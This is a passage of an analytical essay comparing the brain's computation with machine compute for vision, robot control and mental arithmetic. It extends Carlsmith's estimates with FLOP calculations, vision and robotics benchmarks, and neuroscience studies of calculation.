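Carlsmith bases his other estimate from vision on EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs from the standard ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The correct label is among its five best guesses about 95 percent of the time, and one person who tried the same task did about equally well. The network uses 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed.

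Some evidence suggests that such networks work a little like the visual cortex. Their early layers detect lines and edges at particular angles, as neurons in the primary visual cortex do. Signals inside them can predict about half of the explainable variation in how neurons fire in monkeys' early and late visual areas. Carlsmith makes three adjustments to get from the classifier to the whole brain.

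The first adjustment is for resolution. A typical classifier takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values, or about 150,000 numbers in total, while the optic nerve has about a million fibres. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the size of the input, so Carlsmith allows a factor of about 10.

The compute needed for robustness is harder to estimate. Classifiers' performance fell by 40 to 45 percent in the original tests on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show everyday objects from odd angles and in unexpected places. A larger network, BiT-L, does better on ObjectNet but takes about 100 times as much compute to run as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith also considers a factor of 1,000, which he says is arbitrary.

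The last adjustment is for the share of the visual cortex that does the task. Besides classifying images, the visual cortex tracks motion, judges depth, fills in missing parts of a scene and predicts what will come next. In mice, even running changes its activity. Carlsmith's middle guess is that 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity goes to the kind of work a classifier does. He puts the visual cortex at 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so the task would use 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain.

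The middle estimate then runs as follows:

1. Running EfficientNet-B2 on ten images per second takes 10^9 × 10 = 10^10 FLOP/s.
2. Making it as robust as BiT-L multiplies this by 100, to 10^12 FLOP/s.
3. If that work occupies 0.1 percent of the brain, the whole brain needs 10^12 / 10^-3 = 10^15 FLOP/s.
4. If it occupies 0.01 percent, the whole brain needs 10^12 / 10^-4 = 10^16 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's low estimate uses a factor of 10 and 10 percent of the visual cortex, which gives 10^13 to 10^14. His high estimate uses a factor of 1,000 and only 1 percent of the primary visual cortex, which gives 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

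The share of cortex matters most here and has the least evidence behind it, though Carlsmith offers one rough check. In about half of the neurons that one group recorded in monkeys' primary visual cortex, the picture shown explained an average of 28 percent of the variation in firing, and a classifier could predict about half of that. Half of 28 percent in half of the neurons is 7 percent. Using 7 percent instead of 1 percent for the whole visual cortex would lower the middle estimate to between 1.4 × 10^14 and 1.4 × 10^15.

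The estimate also depends on whether the brain is measured by mass or by neuron count. Visual areas cover about a quarter of the human cortex, and the cortex with its white matter makes up about 80 percent of the brain's mass. The visual cortex is therefore about 20 percent of the brain by mass, twice Carlsmith's upper figure for neurons. One percent of the visual cortex is then 0.2 percent of the brain, and the middle estimate becomes 5 × 10^14.

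Such a share may not exist. Carlsmith compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. A wheelbarrow and a horse can both move a load, but no particular part of the leg does what the wheel does.

### What vision models cost now

Classifiers have become better since Carlsmith wrote in 2020, but they also use more computation. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of vision models of very different sizes. The largest learned from images without human labels, and the smaller ones learned by imitating it. With a small addition, the same network can name objects, outline them or estimate their distance. The table gives the computation needed to process images of 512 by 512 pixels, and the accuracy on ObjectNet with one guess per image.

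| Model | Parameters | FLOP per image | FLOP/s at ten images per second | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 6.3 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^11 | 50.9% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 2.2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^12 | 64.1% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 7.2 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^12 | 74.8% |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 1.9 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 78.6% |
| ViT-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.5 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^14 | 79.0% |

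On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the smallest of these models scores 87.0 percent and the largest 90.4 percent, though the largest takes 230 times as much computation to run. The extra computation mostly improves robustness. ViT-H+ takes 30 times as much computation as ViT-S and scores nearly 28 points higher on ObjectNet. ViT-7B takes almost eight times as much as ViT-H+ and scores less than half a point higher.

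These models make two of Carlsmith's adjustments unnecessary. An image of 512 by 512 pixels contains about 790,000 colour values, close to the million fibres of the optic nerve, and the ObjectNet scores measure robustness directly. Replacing the 10^12 in the middle estimate with ViT-H+'s compute gives 2 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The estimate rises twentyfold only because engineers built a better classifier that uses more compute.

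Better training can also reduce the computation needed per image. A convolutional network in the same study, which uses 1.5 × 10^11 FLOP per image, scored 47.7 percent on ObjectNet after ordinary training on labelled photographs. The same design scored 65.2 percent after learning from the largest DINOv3 model, slightly better than ViT-B with about two-thirds of the computation. The computation needed to run a model at a given level of skill therefore depends partly on how much went into training it.

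People also save computation by seeing fine detail only near the centre of their gaze and moving their eyes to look at the rest. Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026), in *FOVI*, calculate that if the primary visual cortex gave the whole visual field as much space as it gives the centre, it would be 1.2 metres long, about 25 times its real length. They adapted ViT-H+ to sample images in a similar way, densely in the middle and sparsely towards the edges. Given one such sample of each image, the adapted model scored 84.4 percent on ImageNet, compared with 87.1 percent for the original, while using about a third of the computation and less than a tenth of the pixels. Naming the main object in a photograph evidently doesn't need a million inputs, so the resolution adjustment may be too large for that task, though not for one like reading small print across a whole page.

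Models that answer questions about pictures in ordinary language need a similar amount of computation per second. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) counts the usual two operations per active parameter for each token of the answer, or about 3 × 10^11 FLOP for 20 tokens from a model with 7 billion parameters. This leaves out processing the image. If the image takes up 1,024 tokens, each needing the same computation as an answer token, that adds 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP, about 50 times as much. In *C²-Routing* (2026), a model of this size with a limit of 1,024 image tokens took an average of about 0.77 seconds per question on a single consumer graphics card. That works out at roughly 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about the same as ViT-H+ at ten images per second.

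### Where machines still see worse than people

On some narrow tests, cheap models already match people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested Gestalt grouping, the way people see separate shapes as belonging together. People answered correctly 71.9 percent of the time, compared with 73.8 percent for ResNet-50, a small network from 2015, and 83.8 percent for the best model. The models' answers agreed with people's answers less than people agreed with one another, so the models seem to group shapes somewhat differently. A comparison of running costs only requires a program to do the task as well as people do, even if it makes different mistakes.

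Other tasks remain much harder. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tests whether models can locate items on a computer screen from descriptions that involve spatial relations. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed to the right place 31 to 32 percent of the time. Human annotators were right 96.9 percent of the time, but they chose between only two candidates, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. The true gap is therefore smaller than the difference between these scores, though probably still large. Model size did not help much. An open model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as Claude Haiku 4.5 on the human-checked items, which suggests that these failures have more to do with training than with a shortage of computation at run time.

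Newer models also make many mistakes on visual puzzles. On *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 53.1 percent. Such puzzles require both seeing and reasoning, so a wrong answer may not be a failure of vision.

Because of these gaps, M(T) is defined for some visual tasks but not yet for seeing as a whole. If ViT-H+ counts as matching people at naming objects, the brain's relative efficiency at that task is at most about 0.02 with B at 10^15. The value for seeing as a whole is probably higher, because a complete system would also have to follow motion, judge depth and track many objects at once. In 2020, a leading program for finding several objects in one image used 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2, and finding objects is only part of what a robot or a self-driving car has to do.

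## What it takes a machine to move

A robot moves by repeating a short cycle called a control loop. It reads its sensors, estimates where it is and how it is moving, chooses an action, sends commands to its motors and starts again, usually tens or hundreds of times a second. The computing power it needs to move is the computation in one pass multiplied by the number of passes per second.

### The control loop of a racing drone

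*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes such a loop in enough detail to count many of its operations. The paper's system, Swift, flies a small four-propeller drone through a course of seven square gates.

The drone carries a camera and an inertial sensor, which measures rotation and acceleration. A program combines their signals to estimate the drone's motion 100 times a second. Small errors add up, so the estimated position drifts from the true one. To correct the drift, a neural network finds the corners of the gates in the camera's images, and Swift uses a map of the course to work out where the drone must be for the corners to appear there.

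A standard method, the Kalman filter, decides how far to correct the estimate. In its simplest form,

correction = K × (measured drift − expected drift), with K = P / (P + R)

P is the squared uncertainty of the predicted drift, and R is the squared uncertainty of the measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter predicts no drift, give or take 20 centimetres, and a gate sighting implies a drift of 50 centimetres, give or take 10. K is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, so the filter moves the estimated position by 0.8 × 50 = 40 centimetres. A blurred sighting would have a larger R and change the estimate less.

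A second neural network, the policy, chooses the action. It takes in 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for the previous command. It outputs four numbers, which set the total thrust and the rotation speed about each of three axes. A simpler controller converts these into motor speeds.

Swift raced three human champions, who had practised on the course for a week. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second.

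The loop has to repeat because no movement goes exactly as planned. Kaufmann and colleagues tested three other methods in simulation, including one that calculated the fastest path in advance and followed it. All three completed the course under ideal conditions, but none finished a lap once the simulation included realistic aerodynamics or sensor noise.

### Running costs

The policy has two layers of 128 units, so the number of connections is

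31 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 × 4 ≈ 21,000

It needs about 4 × 10^6 FLOP/s, at two operations per connection and 100 passes per second. A computer from the early 1990s could have reached that speed.

Finding the gates takes far more computation. The drone's graphics chip has 256 cores running at 1.3 billion cycles per second. If each core does four half-precision operations per cycle, the chip can do 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. This is an upper bound on what the gate detector uses, because the detector takes 40 milliseconds per image and probably leaves much of the chip idle. The main processor and the camera's own chip add a little more. Seeing the course may therefore take up to 300,000 times as much computation as deciding how to fly it.

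Keeping a humanoid robot upright also takes little computation. *HOVER* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to control a 1.8-metre robot with 19 joints. The network takes in the angles and speeds of the joints, the rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, its own recent commands, and an instruction such as where the hands should go. It outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller then drives each motor like a damped spring, pulling harder the further the joint is from its target.

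HOVER has 1.5 million parameters, according to The Decoder. Assuming 50 updates per second, a common rate for such controllers, its running cost is

1.5 × 10^6 × 2 × 50 = 1.5 × 10^8 FLOP/s

Small controllers are not unusual. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a controller with fewer than a million parameters for the company's humanoid robot, Digit. Agility compares the controller's role to that of the brain's motor cortex.

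Handling objects is more expensive, at least with current methods. Many robots now use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, treats Google's RT-2 of July 2023 as the breakthrough for this approach. OpenVLA, an open model that Moo Jin Kim and colleagues released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters and chooses about six actions per second on a consumer graphics card. Each action involves roughly 290 tokens, most of them for the image, so the running cost is about

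290 × 2 × 7 × 10^9 × 6 ≈ 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s

The capacity of a driverless car's onboard computer gives an upper bound on the computation the car uses to drive. The computer that Tesla introduced in 2019 can do 1.4 × 10^14 operations per second, and Nvidia's Orin chip can do 2.5 × 10^14. Some carmakers install four Orins, for a total of 10^15. These are operations on small whole numbers, which are simpler than FLOP, and part of the capacity is backup.

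| System | Parameters | Updates per second | Running cost (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift's policy | 21,000 | 100 | 4 × 10^6 |
| HOVER | 1.5 million | 50 (assumed) | 1.5 × 10^8 |
| Swift, including vision | – | – | Up to about 10^12 |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | 6 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Driverless car's computer | – | – | Up to 10^14–10^15 |

Swift matched champions on one course, so M(T) for racing that course is at most about 10^12 FLOP/s. With B at 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain's relative efficiency at this task is at most about 0.001. The bound for naming objects in photographs is higher, at 0.02.

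### Is movement really that cheap?

HOVER takes surprisingly little computation to run, given that Moravec's paradox suggests movement should take a lot. If the motor areas take up 5 percent of the human cortex, about the same share as in the marmoset, and a quarter of the cerebellum serves movement, then these regions make up about 6.5 percent of the brain by mass. Their share of B is then 6.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s at Carlsmith's best guess and 6.5 × 10^11 at the bottom of his range. Even the lower figure is more than 4,000 times the computation HOVER uses. Counting neurons instead of mass would widen the gap, because the cerebellum has four-fifths of the brain's neurons.

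Insects also suggest that walking needs little computation. A fruit fly walks, flies and finds its way with fewer than 200,000 neurons. If each has the computing power of an average human neuron, with B at 10^15, everything the fly does takes about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s. Six legs make balancing easier, but the fly's brain also has to see and steer.

One reply is that these controllers do only a small part of what people do when they move. HOVER has no camera, so a person or another program has to look at the ground and decide where to go. It stayed upright in about 99 percent of simulated trials, but He and colleagues measured the real robot on only 20 standing motions and showed walking and running as demonstrations. Swift never learned to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit a gate at full speed and carry on if the drone still works. A change in lighting can also make Swift fail.

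A robot that can do more probably needs a larger network. Luo, Yuan and colleagues note that humanoid controllers have stayed modest in size and handle a limited set of behaviours. They found that a larger network, with more data and training, could produce a much wider range of natural movements. A controller 100 times the size of HOVER would need 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP/s at the same update rate.

Robots also have cleaner and faster signals. A sensor in each joint measures its angle directly, while the brain has to infer the body's position from many noisy nerve signals. Swift responds in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone travels about 1 metre in the first interval and 6 metres in the second. A slower controller has to predict further ahead, which takes extra computation. (The comparison wasn't entirely in Swift's favour: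 the human pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second.)

The human body is also harder to control. HOVER controls 19 motors that follow its commands closely, while the brain controls about 600 muscles that stretch and tire. If the computation needed to run a controller grew with the square of the number of outputs, 600 muscles would need about 1,000 times as much as 19 motors, or 1.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Allowing another factor of 100 for the brain's wider range of skills gives 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is within the range for the brain's motor regions.

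Both factors are generous guesses, but they show that HOVER does not prove that the brain moves the body inefficiently. M(T) for human movement as a whole is still undefined. The evidence shows that balance and walking on a simple body take little computation to run. If sensorimotor skill as a whole takes a lot, most of it probably goes to seeing the world and working out what to do with the hands.

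### Where robots stand in late 2026

Results from robots fit that division fairly well. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that most humanoids now walk with learned controllers, which engineers train in simulation and then transfer to the robot. He still thinks a humanoid is rarely the best machine for a job, because a wheeled base is stable and makes planning much simpler.

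Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, kept the notes and code it had written, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

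Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation trial. Astra also had perfect scores at playing melodies on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Adding on an abacus was easier for the best model than putting away a plate, much as Moravec would have expected.

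Dedicated robot models handle objects better than language models in some tests. In the RoboColiseum simulation, four leading language models beat dedicated models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a dedicated model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the instructions mentioned the handles. The average time per task rose from 32 to 58 minutes without reports of how far each movement had missed its target.

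*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for robots in November. The model has already run on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid picked metal brackets out of loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the humanoid succeeded 96 percent of the time, but that DeepMind did not disclose the number or length of the trials. One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands.

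Performance still varies by task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model succeeded 93 percent of the time at closing a toolbox lid and 52 percent of the time at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model scored zero at both.

Progress has also been very fast since September 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares robot-control systems by their odds of outscoring a fixed model from 2024. The leader's odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, projects that at the recent pace the top system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark within a year, up from one in ten now. The projection is based on three months of data, and two models released eight days apart account for most of the jump,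 so the projection could easily be wrong in either direction.

On that benchmark, each finished task takes the top language model about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens. The price allows a very rough estimate of running cost. If a million tokens cost $10 and the model has 100 billion active parameters, both of which are assumptions, then $115 buys 11.5 million tokens and

11.5 × 10^6 × 2 × 10^11 / 1,800 seconds ≈ 10^15 FLOP/s

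This estimate happens to equal Carlsmith's best guess for the whole brain, and the model still fails most of the tasks. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. When a general-purpose model picks up a cup, it also uses parameters that hold knowledge of law and literature, so a specialised system might need far less.

Driverless cars have a longer record outside the laboratory. Waymo found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It has also issued several safety recalls, including two on the same day in late 2026, one of which still had no fix at the end of November. If Waymo's cars carry computers like Tesla's or Nvidia's, the upper bound on the brain's relative efficiency at everyday driving is between 0.1 and 1, with B at 10^15. Driving needs only a few outputs, for steering,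 accelerating and braking, so most of the cars' computation presumably goes to vision and to predicting what other road users will do.

### Why robots lag behind software

Robots have improved more slowly than programs that work only with text, and researchers disagree about why. This lag isn't evidence that controlling a robot takes a lot of computation unless a shortage of computing power caused the lag.

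Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, blamed robots' slow progress on a lack of computing power. Research robots had about 1 MIPS for decades, and around 1980 a robot cart at Stanford took five hours to cover 30 metres. After 1990, the computers available to robots passed 10, 100 and then 1,000 MIPS, and robots began to map offices and drive across countries. Moravec expected 5,000 MIPS to be enough for a "universal robot" that could do almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010.

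That prediction failed by a wide margin. The graphics chip on Swift's drone can do more than 200 times as many operations per second, and robots still struggle to load a dishwasher. Running HOVER takes only about 150 MIPS on Moravec's scale, so a fast computer of the late 1990s could probably have done it. Training it took far more computing. The Decoder reports that Nvidia's simulator ran 10,000 times faster than real time, fitting a year of practice into 50 minutes on one graphics chip. For walking, it seems that computing power was lacking mainly for learning.

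Computing power still limits robots that rely on large models. A robot whose model takes seconds to respond cannot catch a slipping glass, even if the model interprets the scene accurately. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, had GPT-6 Astra choose a two-armed robot's movements directly from visual input. It succeeded 90 percent of the time at a hard object-selection test, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software, but Toropov had to adjust the set-up to allow for the model's delays.

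A second explanation is that robots have too little data to learn from. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that language models could learn from the web and a large share of all books ever written. No comparable record exists of what hands do and feel. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. A thousand robots recording day and night would take a century to collect that much experience.

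Simulation gets around the data shortage for walking, since a computer can calculate fairly accurately how stiff limbs move and push against the ground. Cloth, food and liquids are harder to simulate, which may help explain why robots improved at walking before housework. Language models now lead Playground's ranking despite having learned mostly from other material, which makes the data shortage look less serious. However, Playground suspects that their developers have been training them specifically for robots. GPT-6.2 Astra scores far higher at robot control than its coding ability would predict.

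According to Newman, the human hand has about two dozen separate movements and 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands have as many as 27 movements, and some robotic fingertips contain thousands of sensors, but no robot hand combines these features with human strength and durability. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in a 2025 essay that humanoid robots will not become dexterous by watching videos of people, because video does not record touch. He described an experiment in which a person took several times as long to light a match when her fingertips were numbed, though her eyes and muscles worked normally.

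Poor hands cannot be the whole explanation, however. In 2008, engineers at Stanford used a remote-controlled robot to tidy a living room, so even the grippers available then could do a good deal of housework when a person controlled them. More recently, Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, described how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap arm to paint a copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with very good results after five rounds. Better software has made cheap hardware more capable. A poor sense of touch may still limit robots in tasks like buttoning a shirt, where the fingers block the camera's view.

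The remaining explanation is that physical work demands much higher reliability. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99 percent of them right makes 100 mistakes a day (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, *What “Safe Robot” Means*, 2026). Moravec found in the 1990s that customers rejected robots that got stuck or fell down stairs after a month of flawless work, but accepted one failure every six months. At 10,000 movements a day, six months is 1.8 million movements, so if every mistake were serious, a robot would need a success rate of about 99.99994 percent to meet that standard. The success rate in the Mercedes-Benz trial was 96 percent, or one failure in every 25 attempts, although many of those failures may have been easy to put right.

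Reliability better explains why good demonstrations take so long to become products than why the demonstrations themselves came late. Newman warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Counting from RT-2 in 2023, robots built on language models would reach that stage in 2033 at the earliest, which already looks too late.

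Irpan (2024) argues in *tragedies of reality* that all these obstacles hold robotics back at once because a robot can do very little until someone has tackled them. Researchers in other fields can put off the hard problems and still build something useful. A chatbot can work well without vision, for example, but a robot with poor vision will bump into things even if its balance is perfect.

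## What the brain spends on mental arithmetic

Arithmetic is at the opposite end of Moravec's comparison from seeing and handling objects, because people find it slow and tiring while machines do it with almost no computation. *The Universal Robot* gives the extreme example of William Shanks, who spent several years calculating π by hand to 707 digits. He finished in 1873, but a mistake spoiled every digit after the 527th. In 1989, a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perception.

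### Multiplying 47 by 36

Someone who uses the school method without paper goes through roughly these steps:

1. Recall that 6 × 7 = 42. Keep the 2 and carry the 4.
2. Recall that 6 × 4 = 24, and add the 4 to get 28. The first partial result is 282.
3. Recall that 3 × 7 = 21. Keep the 1 and carry the 2.
4. Recall that 3 × 4 = 12, and add the 2 to get 14. The second partial result is 141, which stands for 1,410 because the 3 means thirty.
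5. Add 282 and 1,410, column by column, to get 1,692.

That makes ten small operations in all, with four recalled products, two additions of a carried digit and four columns in the final sum. Each is easy, but it is hard to keep track of the results in working memory, the brain's short-term store for information in use. Halfway through step 4, a person has to remember 282, the 1 from step 3 and the carried 2. If the problem is out of sight, they also have to remember the 3 and the 4, which brings the total to seven digits. That is about as many as most adults can repeat back in order when they are doing nothing else.

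Dehaene (1997) reports in *The Number Sense* that an adult takes more than two seconds to add 24 and 59. That sum needs three small additions, so each takes about 0.7 seconds. A calculation with ten small operations would take about 7 seconds at the same pace, and people also lose time rehearsing partial results or starting again. Fifteen seconds seems a fair guess for an ordinary adult, although people vary a great deal. A four-digit answer carries about 13 bits, so this is roughly 1 bit per second, slow even compared with the 10 bits per second given for human behaviour.

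### Where the errors come from

In *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic* (2016), Han, Yang and colleagues gave 80 multiplication problems to 47 adults, most of them university students in Taiwan. The last column of the table shows the accuracy expected if every step were as error-prone as the steps in the easiest problems.

| Example | Minimum steps | Correct answers | Expected with equal risk per step |
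|---|---|---|---|
| 35 × 4 | 2 | 91.7% | – |
| 356 × 4 | 3 | 86.1% | 88% |
| 3,567 × 4 | 4 | 72.7% | 84% |
| 35 × 67 | 5 | 59.6% | 81% |

Accuracy falls much faster than the number of steps can explain. Counting each carry as a separate step lowers the last expected accuracy only to 75 percent. The later steps must be more prone to error, presumably because people have more to remember by then.

Other tests that Han and colleagues gave the same people support this explanation. Accuracy at multiplication correlated with scores on a test in which people remembered several digits and changed them by small additions and subtractions (0.62, where 1 is a perfect correlation). It did not correlate significantly with scores for remembering letters or the positions of dots without changing them. In a second experiment, accuracy also correlated with skill at moving remembered dots around a frame, which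 involves no numbers. But two tests in which people only replaced a remembered number or animal name with a new one did not predict accuracy. So the limit may lie more in transforming what is in working memory, as carrying and adding do, than in storing or replacing it. *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* provides more direct evidence that working memory limits speed, because the researchers imposed the load themselves. People took longer to do sums when they also had to remember visual positions.

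Recalling the digit products is also error-prone. According to Dehaene, people who get 7 × 8 wrong usually say 63, 48 or 54, which are answers to neighbouring problems in the multiplication table. They never say 55, although it is closer to the right answer. He attributes this to the associative nature of human memory, in which one item calls up others like it. Association is useful when the sight of a tiger reminds a person what they know about lions, but in multiplication it brings up the answers to neighbouring problems. A computer stores each product at its own address, so 7 × 9 cannot interfere with 7 × 8.

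The psychologist Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues showed people two digits, such as 2 and 4, and then asked whether a third digit had been one of them. People were slower to reject 6 than 5 or 7, apparently because they had added 2 and 4 without meaning to.

Many people get around the problem by memorizing multiplication tables as strings of words, like a nursery rhyme. Dehaene describes an Italian colleague who spoke fluent English after more than twenty years in the United States but still muttered numbers in Italian when calculating. Calculating while reciting the alphabet is also hard, because both tasks need the brain's systems for producing speech.

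### The regions involved

Recalling a product and calculating one use partly different brain regions. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, a review, describes a brain-scanning study of 28 adults. The angular gyrus, a fold towards the back of the parietal lobe, was most active for problems that people said they solved from memory. When they said they used a procedure, a wider network of frontal and parietal regions was active. Multiplying 47 by 36 probably requires both recall and calculation, since each step combines a remembered fact with a procedure for what to do next.

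A 1985 experiment by Per Roland and Lars Friberg suggests how the work divides within that wider network. Eleven volunteers silently subtracted 3 repeatedly, starting from 50. Blood flow increased in the prefrontal cortex and in a smaller region of the parietal lobe. The prefrontal increase also appeared when volunteers imagined walking a route or recited a list of words in an unusual order, but the parietal increase did not. The prefrontal cortex therefore seems to organise the steps of many kinds of task, while the parietal region seems more specific to numbers.

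### An old sense of number

Animals and babies have what Dehaene calls a number sense, an intuition for approximate quantity. A pigeon can tell a small set from a much larger one but will never tell 49 items from 50. For such an animal, 5 plus 5 makes about 10, perhaps 9 or 11. Dehaene thinks this ability is millions of years old and people share it. It would explain how an adult can reject 7 × 9 = 20 at once, without working out the right answer.

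Exact arithmetic is much more recent. Dehaene argues that the brain has no circuit designed for it and instead uses circuits that evolved for other work, such as judging quantity, recognising shapes and producing speech. He compares the result to the wing of *Archaeopteryx*, an early bird, because it works, but clumsily. Only some circuits can be reused for arithmetic, because most of their connections are in place before a child starts school.

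Dehaene describes C.W., a man of normal intelligence who seems never to have had an intuition for quantity. C.W. has to count to tell which of two numbers is larger, so he compares 5 with 9 more slowly than 5 with 6. Most people find 5 and 9 easier because the difference is bigger. He also needs more than three seconds to add two digits, and he multiplies by repeated addition. His case suggests that an intuition for quantity supports even simple school arithmetic, and that other parts of the brain can't fully replace it.

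However, the old and new abilities are not always well connected. Dehaene reports that children can work through 317 − 81 digit by digit and conclude that it is 376, without noticing that the answer is larger than the number they started with.

Advanced mathematics appears to use much of the same brain tissue as mental arithmetic. *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) reports brain scans of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics. Each person heard statements about mathematics or about history and nature, and had four seconds to judge each one true, false or meaningless. In the mathematicians, the mathematical statements activated parietal, frontal and lower temporal regions on both sides of the brain. The same regions responded when people did simple sums or looked at numerals. Language areas contributed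 very little.

Difficulty does not seem to explain the result, because easy mathematical statements activated these regions more than hard statements about history and nature. Excluding every statement that mentioned a number barely changed the result. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, found a similar network in blind mathematicians, along with activity in the visual cortex.

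These results fit Dehaene's theory but don't confirm all of it. A single point in a brain scan covers around a hundred thousand neurons, so the neurons used to add 2 and 4 may not be the ones used to think about topology. The scans also don't show which skill shaped the region. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari pointed out that expertise might change how mathematicians do arithmetic, or arithmetic might lay the foundation for the expertise.

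### What practice changes

In 2001, Mauro Pesenti and colleagues scanned Rüdiger Gamm, a professional calculator who took about five seconds to solve problems such as 68 × 76, along with six people who had no special skill. Gamm used regions in the right frontal lobe and the inner temporal lobe that the others did not. These regions help to store and retrieve long-term memories, and Pesenti's team concluded that Gamm was keeping partial results in long-term memory, which has far more room than working memory. He had been bad at arithmetic at school and began training at about age twenty, for up to four hours a day.

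*Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* reports a similar result within one person, an expert at calendar calculations. The expert's most practised calculations used right frontal and temporal areas like those Gamm used, while less familiar ones produced a different pattern. Recall also removes much of the extra time that large numbers usually require. The prodigy in *Basic and Exceptional Calculation Abilities in a Calculating Prodigy* took no longer on large problems than on small ones when he used only direct recall.

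After years of moving real beads, many abacus users can calculate by imagining them. In *Sequential Neural Processes in Abacus Mental Addition*, Ku, Hong and colleagues (2012) tested one expert who added four-digit and eight-digit numbers this way without a mistake. Ordinary people made significantly more errors on sums with only one or two digits. The experts in *Neural Processing Mechanism of Mental Calculation Based on Cerebral Oscillatory Changes* described seeing an abacus in front of them whose beads moved by themselves, whereas non-experts relied on memorised tables. Brain recordings suggested that the experts might handle parts of a problem at the same time.

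Picturing abacus beads turns arithmetic into seeing and moving, which Moravec thought the brain does well. This change of method helps more than we would expect if poor neural tissue were the only reason people are slow at arithmetic. But the improvement is small compared with the gap between people and machines. Gamm was perhaps three times as fast as an adult who takes fifteen seconds, and practice has not made anyone a million times faster.

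### The cost of one product

With B at 10^15 operations per second, fifteen seconds of whole-brain activity comes to

15 × 10^15 = 1.5 × 10^16 operations

The circuit that does the same job is tiny. A logic gate is a switch that combines two binary signals into one, and any number up to 99 fits into seven binary digits. A standard multiplier for two such numbers has 49 gates that multiply each pair of digits and 42 small adders that sum the results. Of these adders, 35 need five gates each and seven need two, so the total is

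49 + 35 × 5 + 7 × 2 = 238 gates

The answer appears within a few billionths of a second. Converting the numbers from decimal to binary and back would take more gates, but not enough to change the comparison.

A computer needs one FLOP for a multiplication that takes a person fifteen seconds and 1.5 × 10^16 brain operations. Matching the person's speed therefore takes about 0.07 FLOP per second, which makes the brain's relative efficiency about 7 × 10^-17, compared with an upper bound of 0.02 for naming objects in photographs. Foresight Institute's *HEPP* gives an even lower ratio of 10^-18, based on 0.01 operations per second for a person with pencil and paper and 10^16 for the brain.

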